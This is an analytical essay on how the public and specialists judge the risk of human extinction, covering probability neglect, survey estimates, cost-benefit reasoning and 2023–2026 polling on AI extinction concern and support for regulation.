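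Probability neglect could raise public concern about tail risks without raising support for the work that would reduce them most. In the shock and arsenic experiments, participants said what they would pay to escape a danger completely, and people value eliminating a risk far more than an equal reduction that leaves some risk behind. Sunstein writes, for example, that cutting a risk from 0.04 to 0.03 produces much less enthusiasm than cutting it from 0.01 to zero. Research on pandemics or AI can usually only make a catastrophe less likely. Lowering its chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 halves the expected loss, but someone who ignores probability would see almost no gain, and might prefer a ban meant to end the danger altogether.

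### Should officials be shielded from public fear?

Sunstein's remedy is to give regulators some protection from public alarm. Elected politicians have strong reasons to respond to a scare, so he would have legislatures delegate more decisions to specialists, who would weigh the costs and benefits of each measure. He would still have them take public fear into account, because it is a harm in itself and can cause others, as when people who are afraid to fly drive instead, which is more dangerous. If information fails to calm people, he would accept cheap measures that do. He also thinks governments should act when people wrongly believe they are safe, so a protected agency could address a neglected tail risk as well as resist a panic.

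Sunstein developed these ideas in a book, *Laws of Fear*, which Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) criticized in a long review, *Fear of Democracy*. On the blog Balkinization (2005), Kahan called Sunstein's picture of the public the "irrational weigher model". The reviewers thought that people judge a danger partly by what it means for the kind of society they want, a process they called cultural cognition. For instance, someone who distrusts big business may find nuclear power more threatening than someone who admires big business does, even though both have seen the same figures.

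If so, many apparent errors express values, and handing decisions to experts would take those values out of the law. Braman and his co-authors conceded that this effect might be the best defense of Sunstein's program, because it would keep divisive fights over ways of life out of regulation. They preferred to look for procedures that would be rational and also respect people's different worldviews, but admitted these would be hard to design.

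Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality (the limits on how well people process information) rather than an alternative to it. He argued that social influence explains much of the difference between cultures. In his 2002 essay, he had written that governments should respond to people's "reflective values, not to their blunders". Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied that worldviews shape experts' assessments too, and that nobody committed to democracy can simply dismiss the public's perceptions as failures of reasoning.

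Sunstein has the better explanation of the shock experiment. A person who offers nearly as much to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a shock as a 99 per cent chance doesn't seem to be expressing a value. His position is weaker on nuclear waste. Zeckhauser and Sunstein themselves suggest that people may want compensation for the outrage, in an amount that hardly depends on the probability. Someone who wants this because she believes a company has no right to expose her to any danger is not misjudging the probability.

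One way to tell whether people's fear of a rare disaster reflects their values or a mistake is to explain the odds and see whether they change their minds. A citizens' assembly can do this, unlike an ordinary poll, so there is an alternative to shielding officials from the public. Explaining the odds might not always work, though. Sunstein cites evidence that talking about an unlikely danger makes people more worried, even when most of what they hear is reassuring. Sandman and colleagues had more success when a trusted, neutral source compared the danger with familiar ones.

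Sunstein's remedy of protecting officials from public fear also depends on specialists knowing the odds. He accepts that focusing on the worst case can be reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities, and that heavy spending may be worthwhile against large catastrophes such as biological terrorism, however unlikely. His argument is therefore much stronger for shark attacks than for engineered pandemics or AI. Specialists have no agreed probability for those risks that the public could be neglecting, and their own worldviews can influence their estimates more.

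## Do the public and specialists judge extinction differently?

The public might care less than specialists about preventing extinction because it thinks extinction is less likely or would be less terrible. Researchers have surveyed people on both questions, and the public and specialists differ more clearly on how bad extinction would be.

### How likely the public thinks extinction is

For *Cognitive representations of the future* (2006), Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad surveyed 572 people in 24 countries. The word "future" made them think of a point 15 years away on average, and they could imagine little beyond 15 to 20 years. In *Beliefs about Human Extinction* (2009), Bruce Tonn reported that 45 per cent of almost 600 people expected humans to die out. Many thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, and others thought it would take 5,000 or more.

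People give much gloomier answers when asked about the next hundred years. Randle and Eckersley (2015) surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*. On average, respondents put the chance that humans would be "wiped out" within a century at about 25 per cent, and 24 per cent of them put it at 50 per cent or more.

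But the scale had only eleven points, about ten percentage points apart. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to choose zero, and someone who moved up one step out of vague unease was recorded as thinking it was 1 in 10. Eckersley himself warned on the blog Climate Code Red (2015) that the answers might not be carefully thought-out assessments of specific risks.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely human extinction was and let them enter any percentage. The median estimate for the next hundred years was 5 per cent among Americans in both 2022 and 2024. Chinese participants, who were asked about this century, gave a median of 15 per cent, but the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. The samples were small, with between 143 and 251 people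 in each. About three-quarters of each sample chose 1 per cent or more, so most people did not consider extinction a remote possibility.

### What specialists and forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants debated their estimates and could revise them. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. The American public's 5 per cent falls between the two.

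This agreement may be an accident of wording. The institute also surveyed members of the public, whom Bridget Williams describes as college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. Their median estimate for extinction was 5 per cent among those who gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, among those who gave odds in the form "1 in" some number. Readers of the report suspected that examples of very unlikely events had lowered the second group's answers. Whatever the cause, estimates that vary this much are weak evidence of what people believe. An institute employee thought that wording would affect experts less, because most of them already had considered views, but the institute had not tested this.

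Surveys of AI researchers also give different impressions depending on the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave about a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The figure made headlines and drew criticism, including in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

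A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Karanam, a member of the team, took the answers as a sign that most researchers aren't concerned about existential risk in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But a researcher can think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and still worry more about something she considers nearly certain. The same is true of the public, so a poll that asks for people's main worry can't show that they consider extinction impossible.

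The public considers smaller AI disasters less likely than specialists do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

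The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their estimates differed between a future where AI was only a capable assistant by 2030 and one where it matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
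| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster who underestimates the speed of AI progress could therefore underestimate the danger too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Some of the experts' errors were large. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

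To see how much this could matter, suppose that slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities. Someone who gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance would, using the experts' figures, put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If she put the chance of rapid progress at 60 per cent, her answer would rise to 6.8 per cent. The superforecasters' low 2022 estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore deserve somewhat less trust than their general record suggests.

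I wouldn't conclude too much from this, though. Todd's review covers a fairly small set of forecasts, many of them about benchmarks and revenue, and misjudging how fast a technology improves is different from misjudging whether it will kill people. Forecasters have also done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median forecasts for that year were close, with one large underestimate on a cybersecurity test.

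### How bad extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment to separate the harm that extinction would do to living people from the loss of humanity's future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned a version of it into an experiment. They asked people to rank three outcomes:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
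- A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most people ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80 per cent dead as worse and everyone dead as the worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead was worse than the step from 80 per cent dead to everyone dead. The researchers classed anyone who thought the second step was worse as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Parfit held that view but expected most people to disagree.

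In a world of 8 billion people, the first 80 per cent would be 6.4 billion deaths and the remaining 20 per cent would be 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore find the first step four times as bad. If *F* is the value of humanity's lost future, measured in present lives, extinction is uniquely bad only when

1.6 billion + *F* > 6.4 billion,

so *F* has to exceed 4.8 billion lives. A person can reject that without making any mistake in arithmetic.

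The researchers also wrote versions that drew attention away from the victims or toward the future. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, people became sterile instead of dying. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who ranked the outcomes as expected.

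| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People working to reduce existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder about the future | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The gap between the public and people devoted to existential risk is large, at 23 or 19 per cent for the public against 86 per cent for the devoted group. That group was small, and Schubert and colleagues recruited it partly through an effective altruism newsletter, keeping only people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Its answers show what committed people think, and other specialists may think differently.

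The public's answers also changed a great deal with the description. If we assume that the extra information changed minds in only one direction, the British results divide into four roughly equal groups. About 23 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without the extra information, another 27 per cent did so when reminded of the long-term future, and a further 26 per cent did so only when told that the future would be wonderful. The last 23 per cent did not find it uniquely bad even then, compared with 33 per cent in the American sample. The division is rough because different people read each version, and the reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

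Schubert and colleagues concluded that many people neglect the long-term consequences of extinction unless someone points them out. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so deliberation might bring the public somewhat closer to the specialists' view. The utopian version is less relevant to real decisions, since nobody can promise voters a perfect future. Americans in a separate sample expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

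Most people still think extinction would be bad, though. In that sample 78 per cent said so, and people rated funding its prevention as more important than funding other areas of government. In the later surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 66 to 70 per cent said it would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent good.

### How the numbers affect people's priorities

Scope insensitivity means valuing a harm about the same even when the number of people affected differs greatly, as when someone would give $50 to save 2,000 people and $55 to save 200,000. Parfit's thought experiment is poor evidence of it, because people who think the first 6.4 billion deaths matter more than the last 1.6 billion are paying attention to the numbers.

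Coleman and colleagues provide better evidence. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. Among participants who had first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, the median for extinction was 9.5 per cent. The comparison with the city apparently made them notice how much larger a disaster extinction would be.

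Judged by expected loss, it didn't make them notice enough. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. By that standard, someone who would make saving a city from certain destruction the top priority should do the same for a 1-in-8,000 (0.0125 per cent) chance of losing the whole world. Even the lower median answer was 760 times as high. People may not have meant their percentages literally, and some may think no single problem should come before everything else, but these thresholds are hard to explain if people were multiplying probabilities by deaths.

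Lowering the threshold had no clear effect on what people wanted to fund. Participants rated their preference between preventing extinction and each of five current issues, such as health care and education, on a scale from −3 (the current issue) to +3 (preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, not a statistically significant difference. In another experiment, the researchers gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning. The training didn't change their priorities either, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5 per cent.

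People's priorities may depend more on how researchers introduce the subject than on a short lesson in probability. Untrained participants in the first experiment favored preventing extinction, whereas those in the second averaged −0.68, which favors current issues. The first group had just considered a risk that would kill everyone if it happened, and this may have influenced them. The difference counts against another explanation, that people's priorities are relatively fixed.

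Other answers from the same project depend heavily on how the question is asked. When researchers asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant thought the world spent 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk and ought to spend 11 per cent. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People who would rank extinction below homelessness may still want far more spent on preventing it than governments spend now.

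### Are specialists a sound yardstick?

Calling the public mistaken because it disagrees with specialists makes sense only if the specialists are likely to be right, and nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction. The tournament's experts and superforecasters had months to argue with each other, with money offered for persuading others, yet few people changed their minds. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe.

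The results also depend on who took part. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. In addition, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out. The experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually willing to take talk of extinction seriously. Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field's values are unrepresentative could therefore apply to its probability estimates too, especially if experts' worldviews shape their judgments of risk, as Kahan and Slovic argued against Sunstein.

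Experts also share many of the public's biases. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes an experiment with professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen *and* that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone, because the added detail made the scenario seem more plausible. A specialist who has worked out in detail how an engineered plague or a rogue AI could kill everyone may overestimate the likelihood for the same reason.

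Yudkowsky also explains why experts could underestimate the total risk. People tend to underrate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If there were seven independent dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

Extinction could have any of several causes, including one nobody has thought of. A specialist could easily exaggerate the danger she studies while underestimating all the dangers combined, and it is hard to say which error would be larger.

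In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that well-qualified commentators on AI make a different mistake, overlooking the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss exceeds *C*/*L*, so a loss ten times as large reduces that threshold to a tenth. If he is right, these commentators treat a judgment that catastrophe is unlikely as enough reason to dismiss it.

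Price has a good case against anyone who dismisses a risk just because it is unlikely, but he argues from particular examples and doesn't measure how common the error is. His principle also provides no way to decide whether a given probability is low enough to ignore, which leaves it open to Cremer and Kemp's objection about far-fetched disasters with enormous stakes. Still, if some specialists also set the threshold too high, it looks less peculiar that the public would make extinction the top priority only if its probability reached 20 or 30 per cent.

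Officials may be no better than the public at looking ahead. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people involved in governing AI or biotechnology, including civil servants and members of civil society groups. Many doubted that existing policies were adequate, and several thought that only a disaster of some size would bring better ones. One United Nations health official said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". If they are right, officials also tend to wait for a disaster before acting, and moving decisions from the public to them might not give tail risks more weight.

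### When is a lower priority a mistake?

Since nobody knows the true probability of extinction, it is easier to ask whether people's priorities fit their own beliefs. If someone ranks extinction low but changes her mind when reminded of future generations, she had overlooked something she cares about. But someone who has already considered future generations and gives them little weight disagrees with specialists about values. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, a question philosophers haven't settled, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

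Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, try to justify prevention without relying on the value of future people. They think the longtermist argument proves too much, because it also implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation to reduce existential risk. A democratic government can't follow that advice. But they argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

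Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on small reductions in people's risk of dying. This example uses $10 million for each life saved, which is in the range American agencies use, and a population of 340 million. A hypothetical programme would cut the risk of extinction this century by one per cent of its current level. If the risk is 1 per cent, the programme lowers it by 1 in 10,000, which saves an expected 34,000 American lives, worth $340 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. Shulman and Thornley don't use these figures.

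| Who gave the estimate | Chance of extinction by about 2100 | American lives saved in expectation | Most the programme is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | 6% | 204,000 | $2 trillion |
| American public, as a percentage | 5% | 170,000 | $1.7 trillion |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| College graduates, as odds | 1 in 15 million | 0.2 | $2.3 million |

These values are too high, because many people alive today will die of other causes before 2100 and economists usually discount later benefits. But even a tenth of the superforecasters' figure would be $34 billion, and that excludes foreigners and people not yet born. So the argument holds despite most disagreements among specialists about the odds. It would fail if the graduates who gave odds were right, because eliminating the risk entirely would then be worth only about $230 million.

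The assumption that a programme could reduce the risk by one per cent is much harder to defend. At the superforecasters' estimate, a $10 billion programme would have to cut the risk by about one part in 3,400 to break even. Nobody can measure so small a change, and a badly designed programme might achieve nothing or increase the risk. The public is fairly optimistic that the risk can be reduced. Of the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues asked, 92 per cent thought humanity could do something to reduce it at least slightly.

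The method also works only for small changes in the risk of extinction. Economists derive the value of a life mostly from how people trade money against small risks, such as the extra pay for a dangerous job. Multiplying $10 million by the whole population gives $3.4 quadrillion, far more than the country owns. A programme that passes a cost-benefit test also isn't necessarily the top priority, since the next dollar may save more lives elsewhere. A voter could therefore be right to put health care first even if Shulman and Thornley are also right.

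Someone who believes extinction has a 5 per cent chance, thinks cheap and effective precautions exist, and still opposes paying for them is probably making a mistake, even if she cares only about people alive today. The surveys don't suggest that most of the public thinks this way, since people say they want far more spent on prevention. The disagreement over values begins when specialists ask for more spending than the present generation's safety would justify. Shulman and Thornley would let a government add whatever its citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. Specialists who want it to spend more than that would have to persuade the public to care more about those generations, and better estimates of the odds would not be enough.

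## What do polls find about AI extinction risk and regulation?

Pollsters now regularly ask Americans whether AI could wipe out humanity, and in September 2026 most said the idea worried them. This counts against the view that the public ignores catastrophes it has never seen. But the share who are worried varies across polls from under half to nearly three-quarters, partly because the questions differ. AI also gets far more publicity than most existential risks, so opinions about it may be a poor guide to opinions about the others.

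### Levels of concern in 2026

The highest figure, 73 per cent, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. Interviewers asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent were somewhat concerned, and 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

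Two other polls from that month had similar results. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though that is a much broader fear than extinction.

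The polling company YouGov got a much lower figure in *AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,099 adult citizens online between March 31 and April 2. Of these, 18 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Another 38 per cent were not very or not at all concerned, and 18 per cent were not sure.

Part of the 28-point gap between Quinnipiac and YouGov comes from the "not sure" answer. If the people who chose it would otherwise have split like everyone else, YouGov's 45 per cent would become

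45 / (100 − 18) ≈ 55 per cent.

The same adjustment barely changes Quinnipiac's figure, because only 2 per cent of its respondents gave no opinion. A gap of about 20 points remains, and wording probably explains some of it. Quinnipiac asked about an AI system that "could potentially threaten" survival, and someone could be concerned about that and still expect humanity to be fine. Quinnipiac also polls by telephone, and it asked after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. These two polls alone can't show how much each difference mattered.

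People who say they are "concerned" about a disaster may mean that they think it is likely, or that it would be terrible if it happened. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, well below the share who told YouGov they were concerned. The gap need not reflect confusion, since even a remote chance of extinction deserves some concern.

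Fewer people are very concerned about extinction than about other harms from AI. YouGov's spring survey also listed 15 other harms, and the share who were very concerned ranged from 37 per cent for reinforcing social biases to 63 per cent for misleading fake video and audio, compared with 18 per cent for the end of the human race. This result gives some support to the fear that the public would prioritize visible harms, although it doesn't show what people would give up to prevent any of them.

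### Has concern risen since 2023?

YouGov has asked about the end of the human race in almost the same words since April 2023, so its results can be compared over time. The table gives percentages of all respondents.

| Date of poll | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 19 | 27 | 46 |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 | 18 | 28 | 46 |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 18 | 25 | 43 |
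| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36 |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 18 | 27 | 45 |

YouGov (2023) first asked about concern over AI extinction risk shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. Concern had fallen slightly when YouGov asked again that November, and it was down to 36 per cent by late 2024, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found that it rose between March and June 2025. By spring 2026 it was back to its initial level, despite three years of rapid progress in AI.

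The fall and recovery in concern were probably real. YouGov put the margin of error for its 2026 sample at 3.8 points. The margin on the difference between two samples of that size is about 5.4 points (3.8 × √2), and concern rose by 9 points from late 2024 to spring 2026. The one-point difference between the first poll and the latest is too small to show a change.

Concern seems to have passed its 2023 level later in 2026, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published that September, reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023. Concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Liberals made up about 27 per cent of the adults in a May 2026 survey by CBS News/YouGov (2026), so a 19-point rise among them would by itself add about 5 points to the national total.

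The events of that September are a plausible cause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for slower development of advanced AI, and rogue AI agents were in the news. About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. But no pollster interviewed the same people before and after these events, so the timing is only suggestive.

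A partisan gap also seems to have opened. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) was reporting that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans held that view, based on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, in a poll taken for The Economist on September 18–21.

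President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposed slowing AI down, so some people may be following their party. The partisan split would also fit Kahan and Slovic's view that people judge dangers partly through their worldviews. If concern about AI becomes concentrated mainly in one party, its influence will depend more on which party wins elections. But 60 per cent of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, so the split is far from complete.

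### Support for regulation and for a pause

Americans agree more about regulating AI than about whether it will cause human extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. In YouGov's spring survey, 48 per cent wanted much more regulation of AI, 27 per cent somewhat more, and 4 per cent less. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

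Much of this support must come from other worries. Of YouGov's respondents, 48 per cent wanted much more regulation and only 18 per cent were very concerned about extinction, so at least 30 per cent wanted much more regulation without that level of concern. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers was about as popular an aim as human control. A law written to satisfy the public might deal mostly with jobs and fake videos, though some rules, such as independent safety testing, could also help against catastrophes.

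Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported the highest support of the three polls in the table.

| Poll | What people considered | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
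| Politico, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks, or further development for its benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including a stop until safety can be evaluated and a slowdown | 30% |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 per cent chose slowing AI development, the most popular option. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow it but not stop it. Support for a slowdown therefore looks solid, but support for a complete halt shrinks when people can choose a milder option.

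People are also less certain about specific policies. When YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31 per cent were in favor, 40 per cent were against and 30 per cent were not sure. Only 11 per cent had been unsure whether AI needed more regulation. An official could read these polls as permission to regulate, but would learn little from them about which rules to write.

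### How much the method matters

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which is called agreement bias. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21 per cent must have agreed with both. This overlap may reflect mixed feelings rather than bias, because a technology can have both good and bad unintended outcomes. Still, a pollster could make the public look pessimistic or optimistic by reporting only one of the two results.

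In polls about extinction, respondents are mostly asked how concerned they are, not whether they agree with a statement. The questions can still push people toward concern by treating the danger as a serious possibility. YouGov tried to measure this effect in April 2023, after receiving feedback on its first poll. In the second poll, YouGov asked about extinction before mentioning a pause, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI with eight other threats. Concern was 46 per cent in both polls.

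The same poll tested the effect of a leading preamble. YouGov randomly assigned its 1,000 respondents to three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development:

- With no preamble, 57 per cent supported a pause and 22 per cent opposed it.
- After reading about the technology leaders' letter and its fears of "profound risks", 61 per cent supported it and 19 per cent opposed it.
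- After reading about the letter and its critics, 60 per cent supported it and 20 per cent opposed it.

This is reassuring, but each version went to only about 330 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 5 points. The first poll, days earlier, used the same wording as the second version and found 69 per cent support. The 8-point drop between the polls was larger than any difference between the three versions. It may have come from the order of the questions, from declining news coverage of the letter, or partly from chance.

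Other poll questions are more openly leading. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of adults in an Axios Harris poll wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". Hardly anyone wants companies to get it wrong, so this result shows little about how much delay people would accept.

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that used random samples. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37 per cent chose it, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, without offering a middle answer, and 55 per cent said more harm and 34 per cent more good.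 The questions differ, but the comparison suggests that a middle answer attracts mostly people who would otherwise answer positively. If so, leaving it out makes the public look more divided but hardly more worried.

Questions about the pace of AI show a similar pattern. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too fast, 19 per cent were content with the pace, 2 per cent thought it too slow and 16 per cent were not sure. In the AP-NORC poll in October, almost everyone gave a substantive answer: 64 per cent thought the pace too fast, 27 per cent were content with it and 8 per cent thought it too slow. The similarity between the "too fast" figures could be partly coincidence, since opinion may have shifted in the eight months between the polls.

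A sponsor with a stake in the answer can choose the questions and decide which results to promote. The Future of Life Institute's figures on regulation don't look distorted, since it found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and YouGov found that 75 per cent wanted more regulation. The institute's figure for a pause is harder to check because other pollsters offered different choices. AI companies also have a stake, so polls they commission deserve the same suspicion.

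How pollsters recruit respondents may matter more than who funds the poll. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison. He cites one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 per cent. YouGov weights its samples to match the population, but its exact percentages are still less trustworthy than the changes between them, because errors that stay constant over time would not distort the trend.

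Many people may also form an opinion only when a pollster asks for one. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 40 per cent of 1,128 adults polled in August said they understood the issues around AI not very much or not at all. But in the late 2024 poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be concerned about extinction, at 49 per cent compared with 36 per cent of everyone. In April 2023, 63 per cent of regular users of AI tools were concerned, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. Age could explain part of this, because younger adults are more worried about AI and more likely to say they understand it.

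These weaknesses make any single percentage unreliable, particularly for extinction and for a pause. The main finding still holds, because pollsters with different methods and wording all report that many Americans worry about catastrophe from AI and that large majorities want more regulation.

### Opinion outside the United States

American polls don't show what people in other countries think. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more people with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled. In 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18, most expected it to be good for their country.

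Gallup's results suggest that a global assembly might be less eager than an American one to slow AI down. They don't show that people elsewhere dismiss the risk, since someone can like AI and still fear that it might end humanity. Cremer and Kemp want wider participation because everyone bears the risk of extinction, so the views of people outside America matter to their argument. An assembly that represented everyone would contain far more Indians and Nigerians than Americans.

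British opinion looks closer to American opinion, at least in how it responds to news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry grew after a week of warnings in September 2026. Earlier, during the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18 per cent of Britons thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

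### Extinction threats side by side

AI is an unusual test of whether people neglect tail risks, because company leaders warn about it on the news and many people use it every day. Surveys that list several threats give a better idea of how people treat other tail risks. YouGov ran one in April 2023 that asked how concerned people were about each threat, and another in August 2025 that asked them to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction.

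| Threat | At least somewhat concerned, 2023 (%) | Picked as a likely cause, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66 | 55 |
| World war | 66 | – |
| Pandemic | 53 | 26 |
| Climate change | 52 | 34 |
| AI | 46 | 16 |
| Act of God or religious apocalypse | 42 | 12 |
| Asteroid | 37 | 22 |
| Global inability to have children | 31 | – |
| Alien invasion | 25 | 2 |
| Volcano or tsunami | – | 15 |
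| Bees dying out | – | 11 |
| Solar flare | – | 7 |

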